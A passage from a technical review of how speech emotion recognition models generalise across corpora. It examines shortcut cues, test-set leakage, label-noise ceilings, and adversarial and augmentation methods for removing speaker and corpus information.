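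| eGeMAPS, sequence | 0.491 | 0.361 | 0.382 |

Across all 43 models, the rank correlation between home and out-of-domain scores was 0.909 for Emo-DB and 0.843 for IEMOCAP. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues conclude that the best model at home will also be the best elsewhere. That was true of the top model here, but the correlations include ten models that failed to train and scored exactly at chance everywhere. Without those ten, the correlations fall to about 0.81 and 0.68.

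When models have similar home scores, their ranking at home is a poor guide to their ranking on other test sets. The summary and sequence versions of the 2013 features score about the same on podcasts, but the summary version scores 14 points higher on Emo-DB and 13 points higher on IEMOCAP. Five feature sets, including this one, show the same pattern, with the two versions within 2 points of each other at home and the summary version 9 to 19 points ahead elsewhere.

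The sequence models must have learned rules that fit podcasts better than acted speech. Those rules might be shortcuts, such as relying on the rhythm of a particular kind of show. But these models were also trained on random three-second pieces and tested on whole clips, and they may have handled the pacing of acted sentences less well. The comparison rules out differences in labels and raters as an explanation, but it doesn't identify the cue the models used.

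Training settings also make the ranking less certain. When Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tried other optimisers and learning rates, HuBERT's score on podcasts rose from 0.570 to 0.624, a bigger change than many of the differences between models. They did not repeat the out-of-domain tests for the tuned versions.

The study's other corpus, FAU-AIBO, provides a milder unfamiliar test. The children came from two schools, and the official split uses one school for training and the other for testing. The language, robot and labelling scheme stay the same, while the children and the place change. This is close to what the fourth premise requires. But the study gives no score for unseen children at the training school, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from changing schools.

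Results from other groups also weaken the idea that a model that scores better on test data from its training corpus will do better on other corpora. In *Rethinking Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition Benchmarking*, Phukan, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) tested eight frozen encoders on five acted corpora, using five emotions that the corpora share. The table shows accuracy in per cent for three of the encoders, each with a small fully connected classifier trained on the Greek AESDD.

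| Encoder | Greek (AESDD) | German (Emo-DB) |
|---|---|---|
| TRILLsson | 91.7 | 86.1 |
| WavLM | 81.7 | 57.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 68.4 | 61.3 |

WavLM scores 13 points higher than wav2vec 2.0 on Greek but 4 points lower on German. TRILLsson, which Google researchers built for the non-verbal side of speech, loses less than 6 points from Greek to German. Its classifier, trained on Greek, recognises 86% of the German clips, so the labels must mean nearly the same in both corpora. The much lower scores of other encoders therefore need a cause other than the change of language and labels, which may be a shortcut or features that do not match between the two corpora.

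TRILLsson did best on every pair of corpora. However, Phukan and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation and do not describe keeping each speaker in a single fold, so the within-corpus scores may be inflated.

*SETEAB* (Vo, Hoang and Do, September 2026) reports much weaker transfer among IEMOCAP, MELD, RAVDESS and SAVEE. Across the 12 pairs of training and test corpora, average accuracy was 37.5% for the paper's own small network, 32.2% for TIM-Net, another small network, and 27.7% for wav2vec 2.0. On in-domain tests with five corpora, wav2vec 2.0 had beaten TIM-Net by about 3 points. The reversal may not be real, because the wav2vec 2.0 scores may come from different test clips. Every cross-corpus score for the small networks corresponds to a whole number of correct clips out of 240, but the wav2vec 2.0 scores do not.

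### Corpora that the model has already seen

It is getting hard to guarantee that a test set is unfamiliar to a pretrained model. Audio Flamingo 3's training data, which its developers released, includes IEMOCAP and MELD, so testing the model on either one is not a test on an unseen corpus, whether it has had no further training or has been fine-tuned on CREMA-D. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes another audio language model trained on the same two corpora.

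Qwen2-Audio's developers have not disclosed what its 370,000 hours of training data contain, but its scores give some reason to suspect that the data included the test corpora. After fine-tuning only on MELD, a corpus of television dialogue, it scored 86.6 on CREMA-D and 81.6 on IEMOCAP. Zhang and colleagues quote reference scores of 76.6 and 73.1 for supervised models trained on those corpora. Fine-tuning on MELD may have taught the model little about emotion and mainly taught it to give answers in the required format. If its earlier training included CREMA-D and IEMOCAP, the apparent transfer would largely be memorization. The model may also just be good at the task, and it is impossible to tell which explanation is right without knowing what the training data contain.

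Training data can overlap with test data even when no developer is careless. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) points out that CREMA-D and IEMOCAP are popular training data and also appear as tasks in audio benchmarks, so developers who choose the usual corpora will train on benchmark data unless they exclude it. The paper's developers found that their own training data overlapped with a different speech corpus. They had not stored the source clips' identifiers, so they had to rerun the collection process to recover them.

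A model can also influence a test set that it was not trained on, if it is used to filter the clips. *EmoBox* (2024), a widely used benchmark, has in-domain tests on 32 corpora and cross-corpus tests on four. To build the cross-corpus test sets, *EmoBox* used emotion2vec to reduce labelling errors, and also balanced the sets by speaker and emotion. If the filter favours clips that emotion2vec classifies correctly, it may also favour clips that similar models classify correctly, including any they get right through a shared shortcut.

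### A good score does not clear a model

*When Tone and Words Disagree* (2026) treats its tests on unseen corpora as the way to check that a model has learned something general about emotion and has not just fitted the quirks of its training data. A high score does show that the model doesn't depend entirely on features peculiar to the training corpus, but the model could still be using a shortcut that works in both corpora.

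Acted corpora share many recording practices. If two studios lower the gain for shouting actors, or record the emotions in the same order, a model could use the same cue to recognize emotion in both corpora. *When Tone and Words Disagree* uses training data that includes RAVDESS and tests on unseen corpora that include Emo-DB and the Italian EMOVO. All three consist of scripted clips performed by actors.

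A shortcut based on wording can also carry over to a new test set. A model that labels a turn by the sentiment of its words will do fairly well on any English corpus where people say what they feel. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2, a text model, on automatic transcripts of MSP-Podcast and got a UAR of 0.564, higher than all but two of their 43 audio models in the same comparison. An audio model that had learned to rely on the words could do as well on television dialogue as on podcasts while still ignoring tone of voice.

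Models can't use the words to recognise emotion in Emo-DB, because its actors say the same sentences in every emotion. The best podcast-trained model's score of 0.806 is therefore good evidence that it can recognise four acted emotions from the voice. The score is much weaker evidence of what the model does with podcasts, where it can also use the words. In the synthetic-speech experiments, words alone could shift the valence predictions of closely related models a long way. A model that can recognise emotion from the voice alone may still rely on the words whenever they help.

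### A test that isolates one cue

To show that a model's score depends on a particular cue, researchers need to control whether that cue correlates with the label while keeping everything else the same. If the cue is the microphone, they could use the RAVDESS copies that Mathur and colleagues made with six microphones at once, because every performance exists in several versions.

A researcher could build two training sets from the same performances. In the linked set (L), every angry clip comes from microphone 1 and every other clip from microphone 2. In the unlinked set (U), half the clips of each emotion come from each microphone. Two test sets with new actors follow the same two patterns, again using the same performances in both. Writing S(L, U) for the score of a model trained on the linked set and tested on the unlinked one, the effect of the shortcut is:

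[S(L, L) − S(L, U)] − [S(U, L) − S(U, U)]

The first bracket is the linked model's drop in score when the link disappears. The second is the unlinked model's drop between the same test sets, and subtracting it removes any difference in difficulty between them. The control models served the same purpose in the experiment with laughter and applause. With invented scores of 0.80 and 0.55 for the linked model and 0.68 and 0.65 for the unlinked one, the effect is 0.25 − 0.03 = 0.22. Labels, actors, sentences and class proportions cannot explain this effect.

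This experiment would show that a model learns the microphone cue when the microphone correlates with emotion in the training data, but not that published models learned such a cue from RAVDESS, whose original recordings may contain no such correlation. To test an existing model for a shortcut, a researcher would first have to find a cue that correlates with emotion in its training data, and then vary that cue at test time.

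Ordinary cross-corpus tests can still use some controls from Alzheimer's speech screening. *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize* (2026) describes a test that holds out each of four clinical corpora in turn and trains on the other three. The design adds a model trained on shuffled labels, models that receive only age and gender or only recording length, and a model that receives only the name of the corpus. If the model trained on shuffled labels beats chance, the procedure is flawed. If recording length alone does well on the held-out corpus, length is a cue that works across corpora, and a good transfer score may depend on it.

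A drop is also easier to interpret when only one major factor changes at a time. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) takes this approach with the emotions people hear in music and in environmental sounds. Models using wav2vec 2.0 features lost 31% of their within-corpus performance when tested on another corpus of the same kind, and 90% when moved between music and environmental sound. An SER study could likewise compare a move between two acted English corpora with a move from acted to natural English, before changing the language.

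### How high could the score be?

A low out-of-domain score may also be close to the best that anyone could achieve, because the labels themselves are uncertain. Imagine clips that 60% of all listeners would call angry and 40% neutral. A corpus builder asks five of them and takes the majority. The label will be "angry" with probability:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

Even a model that perfectly predicts how people hear these clips can do no better than always answering "angry", which is right 68% of the time. With three raters, as in IEMOCAP, the figure is 65%, and with 25 it would be 85%. Two corpora can therefore have different maximum accuracies just because one had more raters.

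Agreement between raters is also not the ceiling in this example. A single new listener would match the five-person label only 54% of the time, well below the model's 68%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), which studies emotion in text, makes the general point and warns that researchers who estimate the ceiling from the same votes they use for scoring can underestimate it, and so appear to find superhuman models.

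Removing clips that annotators disagree on raises the accuracy a model can reach on a test set. Wongpithayadisai and colleagues recommend dropping THAI-SER clips with an agreement score below 0.71, the threshold at which Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, reaches 0.667. A model trained on the remaining clips would lose accuracy on a corpus that keeps its disputed clips, even if it had learned only how emotion sounds.

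It is unclear how much disagreement between raters contributes to actual drops. *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026) reports that a version of emotion2vec got 56% of clips right where raters agreed more and 54% where they agreed less, but it tested only 65 clips, too few to confirm or rule out a real effect. On FAU-AIBO, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found only a weak to moderate correlation between how much raters disagreed on a clip and how much models did (0.33 with two classes and 0.20 with five). Many clips that people found easy were hard for the models, and uncertain labels cannot explain those errors.

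## Training methods meant to remove speaker and corpus cues

If a model does badly on unfamiliar speech because it relies on speaker or corpus cues, training it to ignore those cues should raise its score on that speech. Researchers have tried this by changing the training objective, the mix of corpora or the recordings themselves. Some methods use recordings from the target (the speakers or corpus in the test). These methods can adapt a model to a setting the developer already has recordings from, but testing whether a model generalises to an unknown setting requires a method that uses no target data.

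### Domain-adversarial training

Domain-adversarial training combines three networks. A feature extractor f turns a recording into features, an emotion classifier c predicts the emotion from them, and a domain classifier d predicts where the recording came from. The domain may be the speaker, the corpus, or just "source" (the labelled training data) or "target". Kaloga and Kodrasi (2026), in *Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification*, give the objective as:

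min over f and c, max over d, of L_emo(f, c) − λ L_dom(f, d)

L_emo and L_dom are the losses of the emotion and domain classifiers, and λ sets the strength of the adversarial term. Training adjusts the domain classifier to reduce L_dom, and the feature extractor to increase L_dom while reducing L_emo. A gradient reversal layer, which Yeh and colleagues used in their depression study, allows both updates in one training step.

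Ideally, the features would keep the emotion but contain no information about the domain. This is possible with the invented actors A and B, because subtracting each actor's average pitch hides which actor is speaking but keeps the difference between neutral and angry.

A domain classifier that does badly is not proof that the information has gone, as Li, Tu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Speaker-invariant Affective Representation Learning via Adversarial Training*. Suppose a classifier always mistakes speaker A for speaker B and B for A. Its accuracy is zero, but swapping its answers would identify both speakers every time. They therefore train the feature extractor to maximise the entropy of the speaker classifier's output:

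H = −Σₖ P(k | x) log P(k | x)

Here P(k | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to speaker k for recording x. H is largest when every speaker gets the same probability, which rules out the swap. But this only applies to the speaker classifier used in training. A new classifier trained on the finished features might still recognise the speaker.

### Effects on unseen speakers

Two groups applied speaker-adversarial training to emotion recognition in 2019: Tu, Tang and colleagues in *Towards adversarial learning of speaker-invariant representation for speech emotion recognition*, and Lian, Tao and colleagues in *Domain adversarial learning for emotion recognition*. Choi, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SISER*, updated the approach with wav2vec 2.0 and a much stronger speaker classifier. The table gives results on speakers absent from training, as percentage accuracy for Tu and colleagues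 and percentage UAR for the others.

| Study and corpus | Emotion only | Speaker recognition as an extra task | Gradient reversal | Entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues, IEMOCAP (improvised) | 53.9 | 54.9 | 56.5 | not tested |
| Tu and colleagues, Mandarin, 250 speakers | 81.7 | 80.9 | 83.5 | not tested |
| Li and colleagues, IEMOCAP | 57.5 | 57.3 | 58.5 | 59.9 |
| Choi and colleagues, IEMOCAP | 56.5 | not tested | 57.0 | 60.6 |

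Gradient reversal raised the scores by 0.5 to 2.6 points, and the entropy loss raised them by 2.5 to 4.2 points. None of these methods used recordings of the test speakers.

The column for speaker recognition as an extra task is a control in which the network learned to recognise both the speaker and the emotion, with no reversal. The extra task raised the score a little in one experiment and lowered it slightly in the other two, so the adversarial gains probably don't come just from having a second task.

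Choi and colleagues report the largest gain, but it is doubtful. They give an average UAR of 62.7% on the ten validation speakers, but the scores they list average 59.6%, compared with 59.2% without the speaker classifier. The adversarial model did better on only four of the ten speakers. These results are hard to reconcile with a gain of more than four points on the test speakers.

Li and colleagues also tested their IEMOCAP models on CMU-MOSEI, without training on any of its recordings. Average accuracy was 31.4% for the ordinary model, 32.3% with gradient reversal and 33.2% with the entropy loss. The ten models trained with the entropy loss ranged from 28.8% to 39.9%, so the average gain of about two points is small compared with the variation between models.

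### Using unlabelled recordings from the target corpus

Domain-adversarial training can also use target recordings without emotion labels, because the domain classifier requires only a label for each clip's corpus. Abdelwahab and Busso introduced this method to SER in *Domain Adversarial for Acoustic Emotion Recognition* (2018). They trained networks on IEMOCAP, on MSP-IMPROV (another corpus of acted dialogue) or on both, and added unlabelled podcast clips for the domain classifier. They tested the networks on other clips from MSP-Podcast.

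Adversarial training raised the concordance correlation of Abdelwahab and Busso's deep networks from 0.31 to 0.38, averaged over the three training sets and over arousal, valence and dominance. Networks trained on labelled podcasts reached 0.59. The adversarial method also used some podcast labels, because Abdelwahab and Busso chose the number of shared layers on a labelled set of podcast clips.

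Part of the improvement came from predictions whose mean or spread was closer to that of the ratings. For arousal, the concordance correlation of the network trained on IEMOCAP rose from 0.452 to 0.489, but its ordinary correlation with the ratings fell slightly, from 0.515 to 0.503. Both measures rose when the training corpus was MSP-IMPROV, and the ordinary correlation went from 0.551 to 0.607.

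Training can be unstable if the domain classifier becomes too good too quickly. Gideon, McInnis and Mower Provost (2019), in *Barking up the Right Tree*, replaced the classifier with a network that estimates the distance between the two corpora's features, and moved both sets of features closer together. They used the unlabelled test clips in training. The method trained reliably and improved on an ordinary network when no target labels were available. When some target labels were available, it helped at least as much as doubling the number of labels, though the benefit shrank as they added more.

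Kaloga and Kodrasi ran the broadest recent comparison, with frozen HuBERT features and separate test speakers. They chose all settings on the source corpus and used target labels only to drop emotions that the two corpora did not share. The table gives the average UAR on the target corpus without adaptation, then the change in percentage points with each method.

| Change from source to target | No adaptation | Gradient reversal | Conditional adversary | DALN |
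|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another English corpus (6 pairs) | 43.4 | −0.1 | +2.1 | +7.3 |
| Another language (12 pairs) | 42.5 | −8.2 | −0.2 | +5.0 |
| Added background noise (7 corpora) | 50.8 | −1.2 | +2.0 | +4.0 |

Gradient reversal helped in only 2 of the 12 language pairs and lost 25.6 points in the transfer from a French corpus to the German Emo-DB. These results are much worse than those of Abdelwahab and Busso, who used other features and had target labels for choosing the architecture.

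DALN, the method that did best, compares source and target using the emotion classifier's predictions instead of a separate domain classifier. It puts the predicted probabilities for a batch of clips in a matrix, with one row per clip and one column per emotion, and calculates the matrix's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values). For two clips and two emotions, the norm is 2 if the classifier confidently gives the clips different labels, 1.41 if it confidently gives both the same label, and 1 if it gives every emotion a probability of one half. Training reduces the difference in this norm between source and target, which encourages confident and varied predictions on the target.

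DALN may therefore improve UAR partly by making the model predict neglected emotions more often, much as correcting the class prior does. Comparing it with logit adjustment would help show how much of the gain comes from this shift in predictions.

### When hiding the corpus also hides the emotion

Gradient reversal can lower accuracy when emotions are more common in one corpus than in the other. Suppose corpora A and B from the earlier example have 1,000 clips each, with 300 angry clips in A and 700 in B. If the features contain no information about the corpus, the emotion classifier must label the same share q of clips angry in both. At least 1,000 × |q − 0.3| labels are then wrong in A, and at least 1,000 × |q − 0.7| in B. The total is at least 400 errors for any q, so accuracy can't exceed 80%, even if every angry clip is unmistakable.

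The conflict arises because emotion and corpus are correlated in this pool. 70% of the angry clips come from B, so features that reveal anger also help identify the corpus. Balancing the emotions within each corpus removes the conflict, but a developer can't do this for unlabeled target recordings.

The conditional adversary in Kaloga and Kodrasi's comparison is meant to avoid the problem by also giving the domain classifier the model's emotion predictions. The classifier can then compare clips predicted to be angry in one corpus with clips predicted to be angry in the other. This method did better on average than plain gradient reversal in all three settings, which fits this explanation, but it depends on predictions that are often wrong in the target corpus.

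Speaker and emotion can conflict in the same way. *SelfTTS* (2026), a speech synthesis paper, describes a dataset in which only one speaker provides expressive speech, and notes that ordinary gradient reversal can't remove the speaker information in that case. In the depression study by Yeh and colleagues, each person had one fixed label, so removing all speaker information from the features would also have removed the diagnosis. This conflict doesn't arise in a corpus like RAVDESS, where every actor records the same mix of emotions.

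### Training on several corpora

Adding corpora can weaken a shortcut without any special training objective. Suppose "low gain means angry" is right for 90% of clips in one corpus and 50% in nine others of the same size. Across the pooled corpora, the rule is right only 54% of the time, so a model gains little by relying on it. But if the model can recognise the first corpus, it can still apply the rule there. And if the corpora have different mixes of emotions, pooling them creates a new cue, because the corpus a clip comes from helps predict its emotion.

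Ibrahim, Shehata and colleagues (2024), in *What Does it Take to Generalize SER Model Across Datasets?*, fine-tuned Whisper on 11 corpora, separately and together. They held out one speaker from each corpus for testing. They report an average accuracy on four emotions of 75.8% with separate training and 78.6% with combined training.

The 11 scores listed for the combined result average 75.4%, not the reported 78.6%, and ten of them are identical to those listed for a different experiment with five emotions. The 78.6% average may be correct and the individual scores copied by mistake. A version that added synthetic examples of the rarer emotions does not have this problem, and its listed scores average 76.8%, about one point above separate training.

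Compared with separate training, combining the corpora lowered accuracy on MELD, IEMOCAP, EmoFilm and ASVP-ESD in all four versions of the pool. On EmoFilm, a corpus of film clips, accuracy fell from 82.2% to at most 68.3% in the combined runs with four or five emotions. All the test speakers came from corpora in the training pool, so the experiment tests generalisation to new speakers but not to new corpora.

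One corpus in the pool, EmoV-DB, has angry and neutral clips but no happy or sad ones, so a model that recognises it can rule out two of the four emotions. A map of the Whisper features shows clips grouping partly by corpus, so the features contain information that a model could use to recognise EmoV-DB.

Li, Glackin and colleagues tested their model on new corpora in *Investigating HuBERT-based Speech Emotion Recognition Generalisation Capability*. They trained HuBERT to recognise positive, neutral and negative emotion, using IEMOCAP, RAVDESS, TESS, CREMA-D and 80% of a filtered version of CMU-MOSEI. One test set, StrEmo, consisted of 496 YouTube clips they had collected for strong emotion.

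| Training data | F1 on StrEmo |
|---|---|
| RAVDESS alone | 0.80 |
| Five corpora, with classes made more equal by dropping clips | 0.82 |
| Five corpora, all clips | 0.86 |

A model trained only on RAVDESS, in which 24 actors speak two sentences, did well, and adding the other four corpora raised the score by 0.06. The full pool had about 17 times as many clips as RAVDESS, so more data of any kind might have helped as much as more varied data. The model trained on the full pool reached an F1 of 0.68 on SAVEE, which was also absent from training. Its overall F1 of 0.78 includes a third test set, the remaining 20% of CMU-MOSEI, whose other 80% was used for training.

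Adding a training corpus can also lower a network's score on an unfamiliar corpus. In Abdelwahab and Busso's experiment, the network trained on IEMOCAP had a concordance correlation of 0.452 for arousal on podcasts. Adding MSP-IMPROV to the training data lowered it to 0.386. With adversarial training and unlabelled podcasts, the network trained on both corpora reached 0.499, slightly better than the one trained on IEMOCAP alone with the same method (0.489).

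Newer work combines these approaches. *A cross-corpus study on speech emotion recognition* (2022) uses the corpus name as the domain label in adversarial training. *Exploring cross-dataset generalization of Speech Emotion Recognition models* trains on several corpora with four kinds of pretrained features and adds augmentation that does not depend on the emotion.

### Altering and normalising the recordings

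Data augmentation can break the link between a cue and the label. If low gain accompanies anger in the training data, a developer can randomize the gain of every clip so that it no longer predicts the emotion. Developers can also simulate different microphones and rooms to vary the recording channel, and alter voices to vary the apparent speaker. This works only if the changes are independent of the label and leave the emotion intact. Random gain also hides how loudly a person spoke, which is a genuine sign of arousal.

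Li and colleagues added copies of each IEMOCAP training clip at four other speeds. When Choi and colleagues reran the model without these copies, its UAR on unseen speakers was 51.2%, compared with 59.9% in the original run. This 8.7-point difference is larger than any adversarial gain on IEMOCAP in the table above, but the two teams' runs may have differed in other ways. Changing the speed also has little effect on cues such as the room or the microphone.

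Tu and colleagues tested cross-gradient training, a form of data augmentation that targets speaker cues. It alters each clip's input features in the direction that most increases a speaker classifier's loss, then trains the emotion classifier on both the original and altered features. Accuracy rose from 53.9% to 57.3% on IEMOCAP but fell from 81.7% to 81.1% on a Mandarin corpus. They suggest that the Mandarin corpus's 200 training speakers already provided enough variation.

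When Kaloga and Kodrasi mixed background noise into the test recordings, their models lost an average of 16 points of UAR, and DALN recovered 4. They did not compare DALN with augmenting the labelled training clips with similar noise, which might have recovered as much or more.

Normalisation can also remove speaker and corpus cues if it uses separate statistics for each speaker or corpus. Statistics from the whole training set apply the same shift and scaling to every clip, so differences between speakers and microphones remain. Separate statistics require other recordings from the target speaker or corpus, as in the RAVDESS experiment by Pepino and colleagues. Abdelwahab and Busso normalised each corpus separately, so even their networks without adversarial training used some information about the podcasts.

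A developer can also normalise each clip by itself. A microphone multiplies the spectrum of speech by its own response, so in logarithms:

log X(t, f) = log S(t, f) + log M(f)

Here X is the recorded spectrum at time t and frequency f, S is the speech and M is the microphone's response. Subtracting the clip's average at each frequency removes M, because M does not change over time, but it also removes the average of the speech. If we normalise pitch this way, actor A's neutral clip at 120 Hz and angry clip at 180 Hz both end up with an average of zero, and the difference that signalled anger disappears.

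### Adapting with a few labelled clips

A developer who can label some clips from the target corpus has more options. In *M4SER*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe a model that combines speech with automatic transcripts. Its adversarial component hides whether features came from speech or text, but does not target speaker or corpus cues. They trained the model on either IEMOCAP or MELD and adapted it to the other, using four emotions that the two corpora share.

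| Labelled target clips per emotion | IEMOCAP to MELD, accuracy | IEMOCAP to MELD, weighted F1 | MELD to IEMOCAP, UAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.3 | 55.5 | 62.2 |
| 5 | 57.9 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| 10 | 58.7 | 58.0 | 67.7 |
| 20 | 59.4 | 58.8 | 68.7 |
| 60 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 75.9 |

Even the first row used target labels, because He and colleagues set aside 30% of the target corpus for tuning, which is more than 3,000 clips for the four MELD emotions. The accuracy of 57.3% is also close to what a model would get by always predicting "neutral" (about 57%), although that model's weighted F1 would be only about 41%.

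Using sixty labelled clips per emotion raised UAR on IEMOCAP by almost 14 points. The corpus has only ten speakers, and He and colleagues do not describe excluding the speakers in the labelled clips from the test set. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning those speakers' voices or the scripted lines.

Tavernor and Mower Provost (2025), in *More Similar than Dissimilar*, adapt to the raters instead. Their model has a separate output layer for each of 1,998 people who rated MSP-Podcast. For each rater in a new corpus, they find the MSP-Podcast rater whose layer's predictions best match a sample of the new rater's ratings, and use that layer without further training. Matching on fewer than 30 labelled clips per rater worked about as well as matching on the full sample.

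On MSP-IMPROV, averaging the chosen outputs gave a concordance correlation of 0.610 for arousal, compared with 0.479 for a model trained on average podcast ratings and 0.438 for output layers chosen at random. On MuSE, a corpus of monologues by 28 students, the average-rating model scored 0.619 and the method scored 0.719. On IEMOCAP, the method made almost no difference (0.629 and 0.631).

Fine-tuning on target labels can teach a model new shortcuts. Tavernor and Mower Provost found that it raised agreement with individual raters' valence ratings by 0.15 on IEMOCAP and 0.11 on MSP-IMPROV, but only 0.02 on MuSE. They suspect the model memorised the words of scripted lines, which recur across the training and test sessions of IEMOCAP and MSP-IMPROV.

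### Whether the cue has gone

The SER studies of adversarial training give little evidence that the features no longer contain the cue. Abdelwahab and Busso, Tu and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Choi and colleagues all rely on t-SNE, which plots features in two dimensions. When clips from different speakers or corpora mix on the plot, the main differences between them have probably shrunk, but a classifier could still identify the speaker from information the plot leaves out.

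Ge and colleagues cite a rising domain loss as a sign that their adversarial training worked. A rising loss may just mean that the domain classifier is too weak or makes systematic mistakes, such as swapping two speakers. Yeh and colleagues did measure speaker identification in their depression study, and found that much of the speaker information remained.

A better check would be to train a new, strong probe to predict the speaker or corpus from the features the model has learned. If the probe does no better than chance, the emotion classifier is unlikely to be using that information. If it does beat chance, researchers would still have to change the cue to find out whether the emotion recognition score depends on it. Repeating the adversarial training with shuffled speaker labels would show how much of the gain comes from the added training objective alone.

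Without such checks, a better score on unfamiliar speech is not evidence that a model relies less on the speaker or corpus. The best-supported gains from hiding the speaker are only about one to three points on new speakers. DALN produced larger gains on new corpora, but its objective applies to the emotion predictions and does not require the features to hide the corpus. Tavernor and Mower Provost improved several scores by matching how the new raters judged emotion, without changing the shared features.
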